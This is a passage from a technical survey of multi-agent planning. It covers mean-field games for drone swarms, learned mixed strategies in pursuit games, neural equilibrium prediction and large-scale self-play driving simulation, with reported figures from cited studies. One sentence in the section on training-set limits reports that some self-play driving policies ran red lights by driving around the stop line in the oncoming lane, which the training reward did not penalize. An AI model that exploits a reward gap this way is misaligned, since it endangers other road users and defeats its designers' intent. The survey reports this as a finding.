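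*Linear Quadratic Extended Mean Field Games and Control Problems* (2023) gives an explicit bound proportional to 1/√(N−1), with constants that depend on the noise, the spread of starting states and the controls. Simulations with 100 to 10,000 agents in *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) agree with the square-root rate for the error in the predicted distribution.

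These results show that a mean-field strategy works in a large finite game, but not that every equilibrium of the finite game looks like a mean-field one. Guo and Laurière point to published counterexamples.

### Tracking the average of 10, 100 or 1,000 drones

A simplified version of a model in Huang and colleagues' paper shows how large the error can be. Suppose N drones hover along a line while gusts push each of them around independently. Each drone wants to stay near the average position of the others without moving too much, so drone i pays

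(xᵢ − average of the others)² + uᵢ² per second

where uᵢ is its velocity. The mean-field planner replaces the others' average with a predicted path a(t). The best response is then u = −(Πx + s), where

dΠ/dt = Π² − 1 and ds/dt = Πs + a

and both Π and s are zero at the end of the horizon. If a is constant, the solution is s = −Πa, so each drone moves towards a with velocity −Π(x − a). Drones on either side of the average are pulled in equally, so the expected average stays at a, as predicted. With a long horizon, Π is close to 1 for most of the flight, and a drone that is one metre off moves back at one metre per second.

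These two equations are the same for any N. The actual average still wanders because the gusts don't cancel exactly. If the gusts are strong enough to give each drone's position a standard deviation of one metre, we can work out the error exactly:

| Drones | Typical error in the predicted average | Cost per drone per second | Most that one drone could save | Work per time step for a general feedback solver (N⁴) |
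|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 cm | 2.11 | 1.3% | 10⁴ |
| 100 | 10 cm | 2.01 | 0.13% | 10⁸ |
| 1,000 | 3 cm | 2.00 | 0.013% | 10¹² |

The fourth column assumes a drone that can see all the others. It would aim for a point halfway between the predicted average and the actual one, which saves 1/(4(N−1)) per second. A drone that sees only its own position can't save anything, because it can't infer from that position how the others have drifted.

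The possible saving falls tenfold with each row, faster than the 1/√N bound requires, because a small steering error raises a quadratic cost only in proportion to the error's square. The approximation is already good with ten drones, but this is an easy game because drones incur no penalty for being close to one another. The last column also overstates the advantage somewhat, because a solver designed for identical drones could exploit the symmetry and need far less computation.

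### A hundred drones and a narrow gate

*Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) simulates a harder task, in which 25, 50 or 100 drones fly through a gate 2.3 metres wide. The method solves the mean-field game once in advance for each layout and swarm size, producing a map in which each drone looks up the velocity for its position. During the flight, each drone also steers away from places that are more crowded than planned.

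The loop converged only when the model included random drift, which the simulated drones don't have. Over ten seconds, this drift spreads the planned crowd by about three metres, more than the width of the gate. The plan is therefore an equilibrium for a more erratic swarm than the simulated one. Mikołajczyk and colleagues use the plan mainly for its routes and rely on corrections during flight for the rest.

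A separate safety filter keeps individual drones apart. It changes each drone's velocity as little as possible while keeping it clear of its eight nearest neighbours. The filter needs to know where those neighbours are, and the drones take turns on one radio channel, in slots of 5 ms. With 100 drones, a position can be half a second old. The table gives the share of drones that came within 30 cm of another, which counts as a collision:

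| Drones | Time between updates | Collided, using old positions | Collided, with learned prediction of current positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.125 s | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.25 s | 48% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.5 s | 100% | 9% |

Without the delay, no drones collided at any of the three sizes, even with noisy measurements. Adding agents thus doesn't enlarge the planning problem, but it still limits the swarm through communication.

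Old positions harmed the routing much less than the safety filter, because a crowd that moves together has about the same density half a second later. In a layout with two gates and 100 drones, every drone still collided when current positions were predicted only for the routing, while predicting them only for the safety filter cut collisions to 11%. The simulated drones kept flying after a collision, so these figures don't measure how many drones a real swarm would lose.

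### What a density leaves out

The safety filter is necessary because a density doesn't specify the distance between any two agents. If drones were scattered independently at one per square metre, each would have about a one-in-four chance of being within 30 cm of another. A planner can penalize high density, but that only makes such encounters less common.

The error bound doesn't cover hard collision limits either, because it requires each agent to have a small, smooth effect on the others' costs. Cardaliaguet's example is a cost that depends only on the agent farthest from a fixed point. Moving that agent can change the cost a lot while hardly changing the distribution. The same is true of a cost that depends only on the nearest neighbour.

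At a junction with a few cars, no car is negligible. The basic model also gives every agent the same rule, so two cars in equivalent positions can't agree that one goes first. In the earlier merging example with a mediator, that leaves only the randomized equilibrium, in which the cars sometimes collide. Solvers that model each car individually are much better suited to this problem and fast enough for a few cars.

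A large crowd can also contain one agent that affects everyone, such as a bus driving through a pedestrian square, and the bus's influence doesn't become negligible as more pedestrians are added.

### Types, major players and networks

Several extensions relax the assumption that agents are interchangeable and negligible. Huang and colleagues already allow K classes of agents, each with its own value function and density, so the work grows with K instead of N. But if the planner assumes that 10% of a crowd are cyclists and the true share is 15%, ε stays at 0.05 however large the crowd is. According to *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025), the error also depends on how many agents each population has and how strongly the others respond to it, so having a thousand pedestrians doesn't offset the error from having only four cyclists if everyone has to watch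 the cyclists.

For the bus, a planner can use a major-minor game, which treats one agent individually and the rest as a population. Each pedestrian's value function then also depends on the bus's state. If that state is just the bus's position along its route, representing it with 50 grid points increases the grid from 2,500 cells to 125,000. If the bus's movements are uncertain, the crowd's density also becomes random, so a single forward calculation is no longer enough.

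Network versions let agents respond more strongly to some agents than to others. Huang, Caines and Malhamé's *A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle* gives each agent its own weighted average of the others, with weights that can reflect distance. Graphon games use a function of two agents' types to describe the weight between them in a very large network.

When agents interact locally, the error depends on how many neighbours an agent has, so a large total population isn't enough to make it small. *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with Hybrid Local-Global Interactions on Manifolds* (2026) simulated 400 agents and found that, as the average number of connections grew, the error came closer to shrinking in proportion to one over the square root of that number. At that rate, an agent with 16 neighbours has an error five times as large as one connected to all 400. A pedestrian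 who reacts only to the four nearest people is therefore still in a small game, even in a crowd of thousands.

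## Computing in advance: learned strategies for pursuit and driving

A planner can also do most of its computing before the robot moves, by training a neural network on many possible situations. Training may take minutes or days, but at run time the planner only has to evaluate the network. This is appealing for fast-moving tasks, where Zhang and Tsiotras describe controlling more than four agents as still elusive. The Player Selection Network is trained to decide which game to solve, whereas the methods below use training to replace much of the solving.

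### Why an evader needs several plans

*Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2022) studies the game of tag, in which a pursuer chases an evader around a small arena. An evader that commits to one trajectory loses to a pursuer that can predict it.

In a simplified version, each player picks a position between −1 and 1. The pursuer wants to minimize the squared distance between them, and the evader wants to maximize it. No pair of fixed positions is an equilibrium, because the pursuer would move onto the evader and the evader would then move away. In equilibrium, the evader picks one of the two ends at random, with equal probability, and the pursuer picks the middle. The middle is the pursuer's best response to that random choice, and the evader can't do better than an end against a pursuer in the middle. The equilibrium therefore needs only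 two candidate positions for the evader and one for the pursuer.

A lifted trajectory game applies this to whole trajectories. Each player has a few candidates and a probability for each:

1. Each player's network reads both players' states and outputs several references, such as rough control sequences.
2. An optimizer turns each reference into the closest trajectory that obeys the dynamics, the speed limit and the walls of the arena.
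3. The planner computes the cost of every pairing, which gives a small payoff table.
4. The Lemke-Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player tables, finds equilibrium probabilities.
5. During training, the program calculates how each player's expected cost depends on its network, and both networks take a small step that lowers their own player's cost.

The candidate trajectories improve here because gradients pass through the solution of the payoff table. In SearchBot, a network also proposed candidates and a small game mixed them, but the search didn't adjust the candidates. Suppose the players end up 1 metre apart if they go to the same side and 3 metres apart otherwise. Each goes left half the time, so the average distance is 2 metres. A small change to the evader's left trajectory would raise the distance from 3 to 3.4 metres when the pursuer goes right. This pairing occurs a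 quarter of the time, so the gain estimated from the gradient is 10 cm. The actual gain is 9 cm because the pursuer responds by going left 55% of the time.

### Results in the tag game

Training from scratch took less than three minutes on a laptop, and the trained program computed a mixed strategy in 2 ms on average. Over 50 starting positions, a pursuer with two learned trajectories did better on average than one that mixed over as many as 20 randomly sampled trajectories.

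Peters and colleagues also matched players with mixed strategies against players with a single plan. The table gives the pursuer's cost, which is roughly the average distance between the players, so the evader wants it to be high.

| | Evader mixes | Evader has one plan |
|---|---|---|
| Single 20-step plan, pursuer mixes | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Single 20-step plan, pursuer has one plan | 1.67 | 1.37 |
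| Repeated replanning, pursuer mixes | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| Repeated replanning, pursuer has one plan | 1.46 | 0.90 |

Whatever the pursuer does, the evader does better by mixing plans, and a pursuer facing a mixing evader does best by mixing too. Against an evader with one plan, though, a mixing pursuer does worse than a pursuer with one plan, because it hedges against turns the evader never makes.

Tag is a favourable case because it is a two-player, zero-sum game. In such games, players who compute different equilibria still do as well as if they had computed the same one, which isn't true of two cars at a merge. Randomizing is also much more useful to an evader than to a merging car, which benefits from being predictable.

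*Strategizing at Speed* (2026) applies part of this design to drone racing. It trains a network for each drone to minimize that drone's average cost over many starting states, and again passes the network's output through a trajectory optimizer.

Peters and colleagues call the lifted method particularly promising for many players because a computer can fill the payoff table in parallel, but they tested it with only two players. For ten players with two candidates each, the planner needs 20 trajectory optimizations, but the table has 1,024 combinations. With five candidates each, it needs 50 optimizations and the table has 9.8 million combinations. Parallel hardware helps far more with the optimizations than with the combinations, because each added player doubles the number of combinations when players have two candidates and quintuples it when they have five.

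### Predicting the equilibrium directly

A network can also output every agent's equilibrium plan at once, without a payoff table. *Learning Approximate Solutions to Multiparametric Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Bemporad and Tatarenko, 2026) describes how to train such a network to minimize the equilibrium gap, the same total of possible savings that Naidja and colleagues minimized during driving. This requires solving single-agent problems to find best responses, but it doesn't require solved equilibria. Solving thousands of games and training the network to imitate the solutions is slow, and a game with several equilibria has no single correct answer to imitate.

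The trained networks predict an equilibrium in less than half a microsecond. In one family of games, where each agent chooses a single number, training took 17 seconds for two agents and 348 seconds for ten. Training time grew roughly as N^1.9, where N is the number of agents, while the training set grew from 1,000 to 9,000 samples. Even with more samples, accuracy fell, and the average squared distance from a best response was about 300 times as large with ten agents as with two. These games are small, with one decision per agent, so the training times are little guide to how long training would take for ten cars with 20 time steps each.

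The predictions can also break constraints. In linear-quadratic games with two to four agents and variables between −1 and 1, the worst violation was 0.21. Bemporad and Tatarenko suggest moving each prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. This takes longer than evaluating the network but should still be much faster than solving the game. However, the corrected plans may be further from an equilibrium than the original predictions.

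Merging is harder for such a network. Suppose the merging car should end up one length ahead of another car if it starts far enough forward, and one length behind otherwise. A standard network's output changes continuously with its input, so for some starting positions it must put the two cars side by side. Bemporad and Tatarenko prove that a continuous solution exists under certain conditions, but those conditions imply that the kind of equilibrium they consider is unique. A lifted game can avoid the problem by having one candidate for merging ahead and another for merging behind, and switching between them.

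Prediction is easier to trust in games without collisions. *BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph network to predict how much effort each member of a network will put into security when everyone's risk depends on their neighbours. This is up to 43 times faster per game than repeated best responses.

### Learned values and learned starting points

A less drastic option is to keep an optimizer at run time but give it a learned estimate of how the interaction will end. In *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sampled about 1,800 starting situations for two-car races and solved the games offline with DG-SQP, the solver that needed up to two minutes for some hairpin games. They then trained a small network to predict how far ahead each car would finish. At run time, an ordinary planner with collision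 constraints plans one second ahead and includes the network's prediction when scoring the final state.

In all 100 simulated races, a car with the learned estimate started in front and beat a faster car that simply maximized its lead. When neither car used the estimate, the faster one won about half the races. At an intersection, the planner with the estimate found feasible plans from start to finish in at least 97% of runs in each of eight scenarios, with no gridlock. The simpler planner did so in 0% to 95% of runs, depending on the scenario. Each solve took 0.06 to 0.10 seconds.

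These are large gains for little extra computing. But the planners were given the other car's actual planned trajectory, with some noise added in the races, so the tests don't show how well they would work if they had to predict what an unfamiliar car would do. Kim and colleagues also trained a separate network for each intersection scenario, because a larger network covering all of them would have slowed the optimizer.

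A network can instead supply the solver's starting guess. A bad guess wastes time, but the solver can still move away from it. *The Right Solver at the Right Time* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns both where to start and when to change solvers. In one game where an algorithm began to oscillate, switching to another after 20 payoff evaluations reduced the average equilibrium gap over the whole run by 69%. Across new games with three to five options per player, the full method reduced that average by 26.5–43.8% compared with a learned start and a fixed solver.

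Those are two-player payoff tables. In a trajectory game, a good starting guess should reduce the number of solver steps, but the computation per step still grows just as fast with N. The guess may also determine which car goes first, so whoever trains the network partly chooses the equilibrium.

### How much a graphics processor helps

Many of these methods must solve a batch of separate optimization problems, which suits graphics processors. *GATO* (2025) solves tens to low hundreds of trajectory problems at once, the kind of batch that a lifted game with many candidates would produce.

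The gain from solving problems in batches on a graphics processor depends on the type of problem. *Scaling Nonlinear Optimization* (2026) presents a solver for problems with general constraints. Some of these problems take many more iterations than others, so a simple batch would leave most of the processor idle until the slowest one finished. The solver therefore batches individual iterations. On three quadrotor tasks, one graphics processor achieved 31–70% of the throughput of 64 copies of IPOPT on a 64-core machine, equivalent to roughly 20 to 45 processor cores. That is useful on a robot but far below the thousandfold gains that people sometimes expect.

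Faster hardware also allows only a limited increase in the number of agents, N. A 20-fold speedup allows 2.7 times as many agents in the same time if the work grows like N³, but only two more agents if it grows like 3ᴺ. Speedups help grid solvers even less. Across six test systems, the grid solver in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) was 2.0 to 4.6 times faster than an existing library that also runs on a graphics processor. At 50 grid points per dimension, adding one dimension would multiply the number of grid points by 50, which is more than ten times the largest of those speedups.

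### Self-play with 150 road users

Self-play moves the most computation into training. Every vehicle in a simulator uses the same network, which is trained by reinforcement learning. This training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. As the network improves, the other vehicles around each vehicle also drive better, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum.

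The largest published example is Gigaflow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). It simulated 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Each agent had its own destination, size and driving style, and no agent could see another's destination or style. Some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It cost under $8,000, based on the reported rate of less than $5 per million km.

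The agents gradually learned to merge during training, and none of them solved a game while driving. In a test where several highway lanes narrowed to one, they crashed early in training. After about 3 million km, those in the far lane sometimes merged successfully, and after 90 million km, all of them did so reliably.

The network made 7.4 million decisions per second during training. This figure measures throughput, because the network processed decisions in batches of 2.6 million, and each batch took about a third of a second. A single car needs only one pass through a network with six million parameters, and that pass should easily fit within 100 ms.

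The trained policy did very well on tests it had not trained for. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. In long simulations where every vehicle used the policy and put safety first, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents. Traffic made up of its own copies is the easiest for it to drive in. All the tests were in simulation.

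Showing that the policy is an equilibrium would require training one vehicle to exploit the others and finding that it couldn't do better than by following the policy. Good driving scores don't show this. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which trained up to 64 agents together, notes that most successes of self-play are in variants of zero-sum games, and driving probably isn't one.

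It is also unclear how much of the success comes from interaction between learning agents. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training one vehicle in recorded and rule-based traffic with self-play between that vehicle and up to ten others. Average performance was similar, and self-play had no consistent advantage.

### Where the number of agents still matters

Training moves the extra computation that more agents require to an earlier stage, when more time is available. In several places, the amount of computation still grows as agents are added.

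A network that learns from solved games must be trained on enough combinations of positions and speeds. The racing network of Kim and colleagues has eight inputs, four per car, and its 1,800 samples are equivalent to a grid with about 2.5 values per input. The same density would take 76,000 samples for three cars, 3.2 million for four and about 2 × 10¹⁶ for ten. The real requirement should be much lower, because networks can generalize between samples and cars that are far apart need few examples. With more cars, though, each sample also requires solving a larger game.

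The network's architecture also affects how much driving it can train on in a given time. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 agents per scene. Each agent observes up to 63 nearby objects and 200 pieces of road. One of their networks processes these items separately and keeps the largest value of each feature. The other is a Transformer, which compares every item with every other, or about 69,000 pairs. Both have around 600,000 parameters. In 8–10 days on one graphics processor, the first network trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57.

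If every agent could see all the others, comparing all pairs would take N² operations per agent and N³ for the whole scene, so training computation would again grow cubically. Limiting each agent to its 63 nearest objects prevents this but, like other nearest-neighbour rules, can leave out fast-approaching agents. Memory use can also grow with the number of agents. A graph network in *Finite-Agent Stochastic Differential Games on Large Graphs* (2025) needed an extra factor of N in memory to store its training calculations.

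More agents also create more kinds of encounters, and the training set has to include them. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) varied the number of maps used for self-play and tested the resulting policies among rule-based cars:

| Training maps | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.6% |
| 100 | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 7.6% |

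Most of the improvement came within the first 1,000 maps. Gigaflow used only eight maps, but it randomly stretched and flipped them and added up to 150 road users, so the number of maps is a poor measure of variety.

### Samples that don't multiply with the agents

A theoretical result in *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the amount of practice many agents need needn't grow with the number of joint actions. The result applies to games with a finite number of states and actions. Earlier methods needed a number of practice games that grew with the product of all agents' action counts, which is about 9.8 million for ten cars with five manoeuvres each. In V-learning, the corresponding factor is the number of actions available to the agent with the most, which is five in this example.

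The saving comes from what each agent stores. Q-learning, a standard method, would estimate a value for every joint action in every state. A V-learning agent keeps only one value per state and time step, along with a rule for choosing its own actions that works much like regret matching. It updates both from its own rewards and doesn't need to know what the others did. If S is the number of states, A the largest action set and ε the most an agent may still gain by deviating, the agents need about

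T⁵SA/ε²

practice games, ignoring logarithmic factors, to learn a coarse correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium takes A² in place of A. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently proves bounds with the same dependence on the largest action set.

In traffic, S can be very large because it counts the joint states of all the cars. If each of ten cars can be in 100 places, S is 10²⁰. V-learning removes the exponential growth in joint actions but not in joint states, so it helps most when agents share a small state, such as the phase of a traffic light.

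V-learning reaches a Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. With more players, the learned strategies are generally correlated, so independent cars need a mediator to carry them out. Computing an exact Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in games without states, so a better learning algorithm is unlikely to remove this limit for games in general. It might be possible to do better in games with special structure. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) studies games where each agent's reward depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions. It also proves convergence only to a coarse correlated equilibrium and leaves Nash equilibria for future work.

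### Outside the training set

A trained network outputs a plan even when its input is unlike anything in training, whereas a solver that fails to converge can report the failure. The policies that Sisask and colleagues trained on a map of Tartu scored about 30 out of 100 on the main CARLA driving benchmark, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They sometimes stopped halfway around tight bends, probably because that map had none like them. Some ran red lights by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane, which the training reward didn't penalize.

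Policies trained by self-play can also learn conventions that people don't share. In 63 tests on the Tartu map, two copies of the policy approached a junction on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a yield line. They never collided, but in 59% of tests the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the yield line changed who yielded in only one test. The convention worked between copies of the policy, but a human driver on the side road would expect the car on the main road to go first.

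Training can include some human behaviour to reduce this mismatch. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the policy for staying close to a model of human driving, much as Diplodocus stays close to human play. In the map experiment, adding just 30 minutes of human demonstrations to training on 100 maps cut the collision rate from 34.6% to 22.4%.

Putting a solver after the network is better for physical safety. In a lifted game, the trajectory optimizer enforces each player's own limits, so a poor network output can make the plan worse but never sends a player through a wall. Players can still collide with each other, because Peters and colleagues model all interaction through costs. Kim and colleagues' planner does include collision constraints, but only against the other car's predicted path.

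A reachability filter can avoid relying on that prediction. It computes in advance the relative positions from which another vehicle could force a collision, and overrides the network only near those positions. For two vehicles at fixed speeds, this takes a three-dimensional grid, and the ego car can look up each neighbour in the same table. Nine neighbours therefore require nine lookups instead of a joint grid for ten cars. However, the pairwise guarantee doesn't cover a car caught between two others, since the manoeuvre that avoids one may lead into the other.

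A planner can test for equilibrium separately with the best-response check that Khakpour and colleagues used. This takes N single-agent solves, which can run in parallel. But neither check makes the agents coordinate. In some of the CARLA runs, a vehicle controlled by the policy pulled out to pass another and met an oncoming one. The two vehicles braked in time but then stayed stopped.
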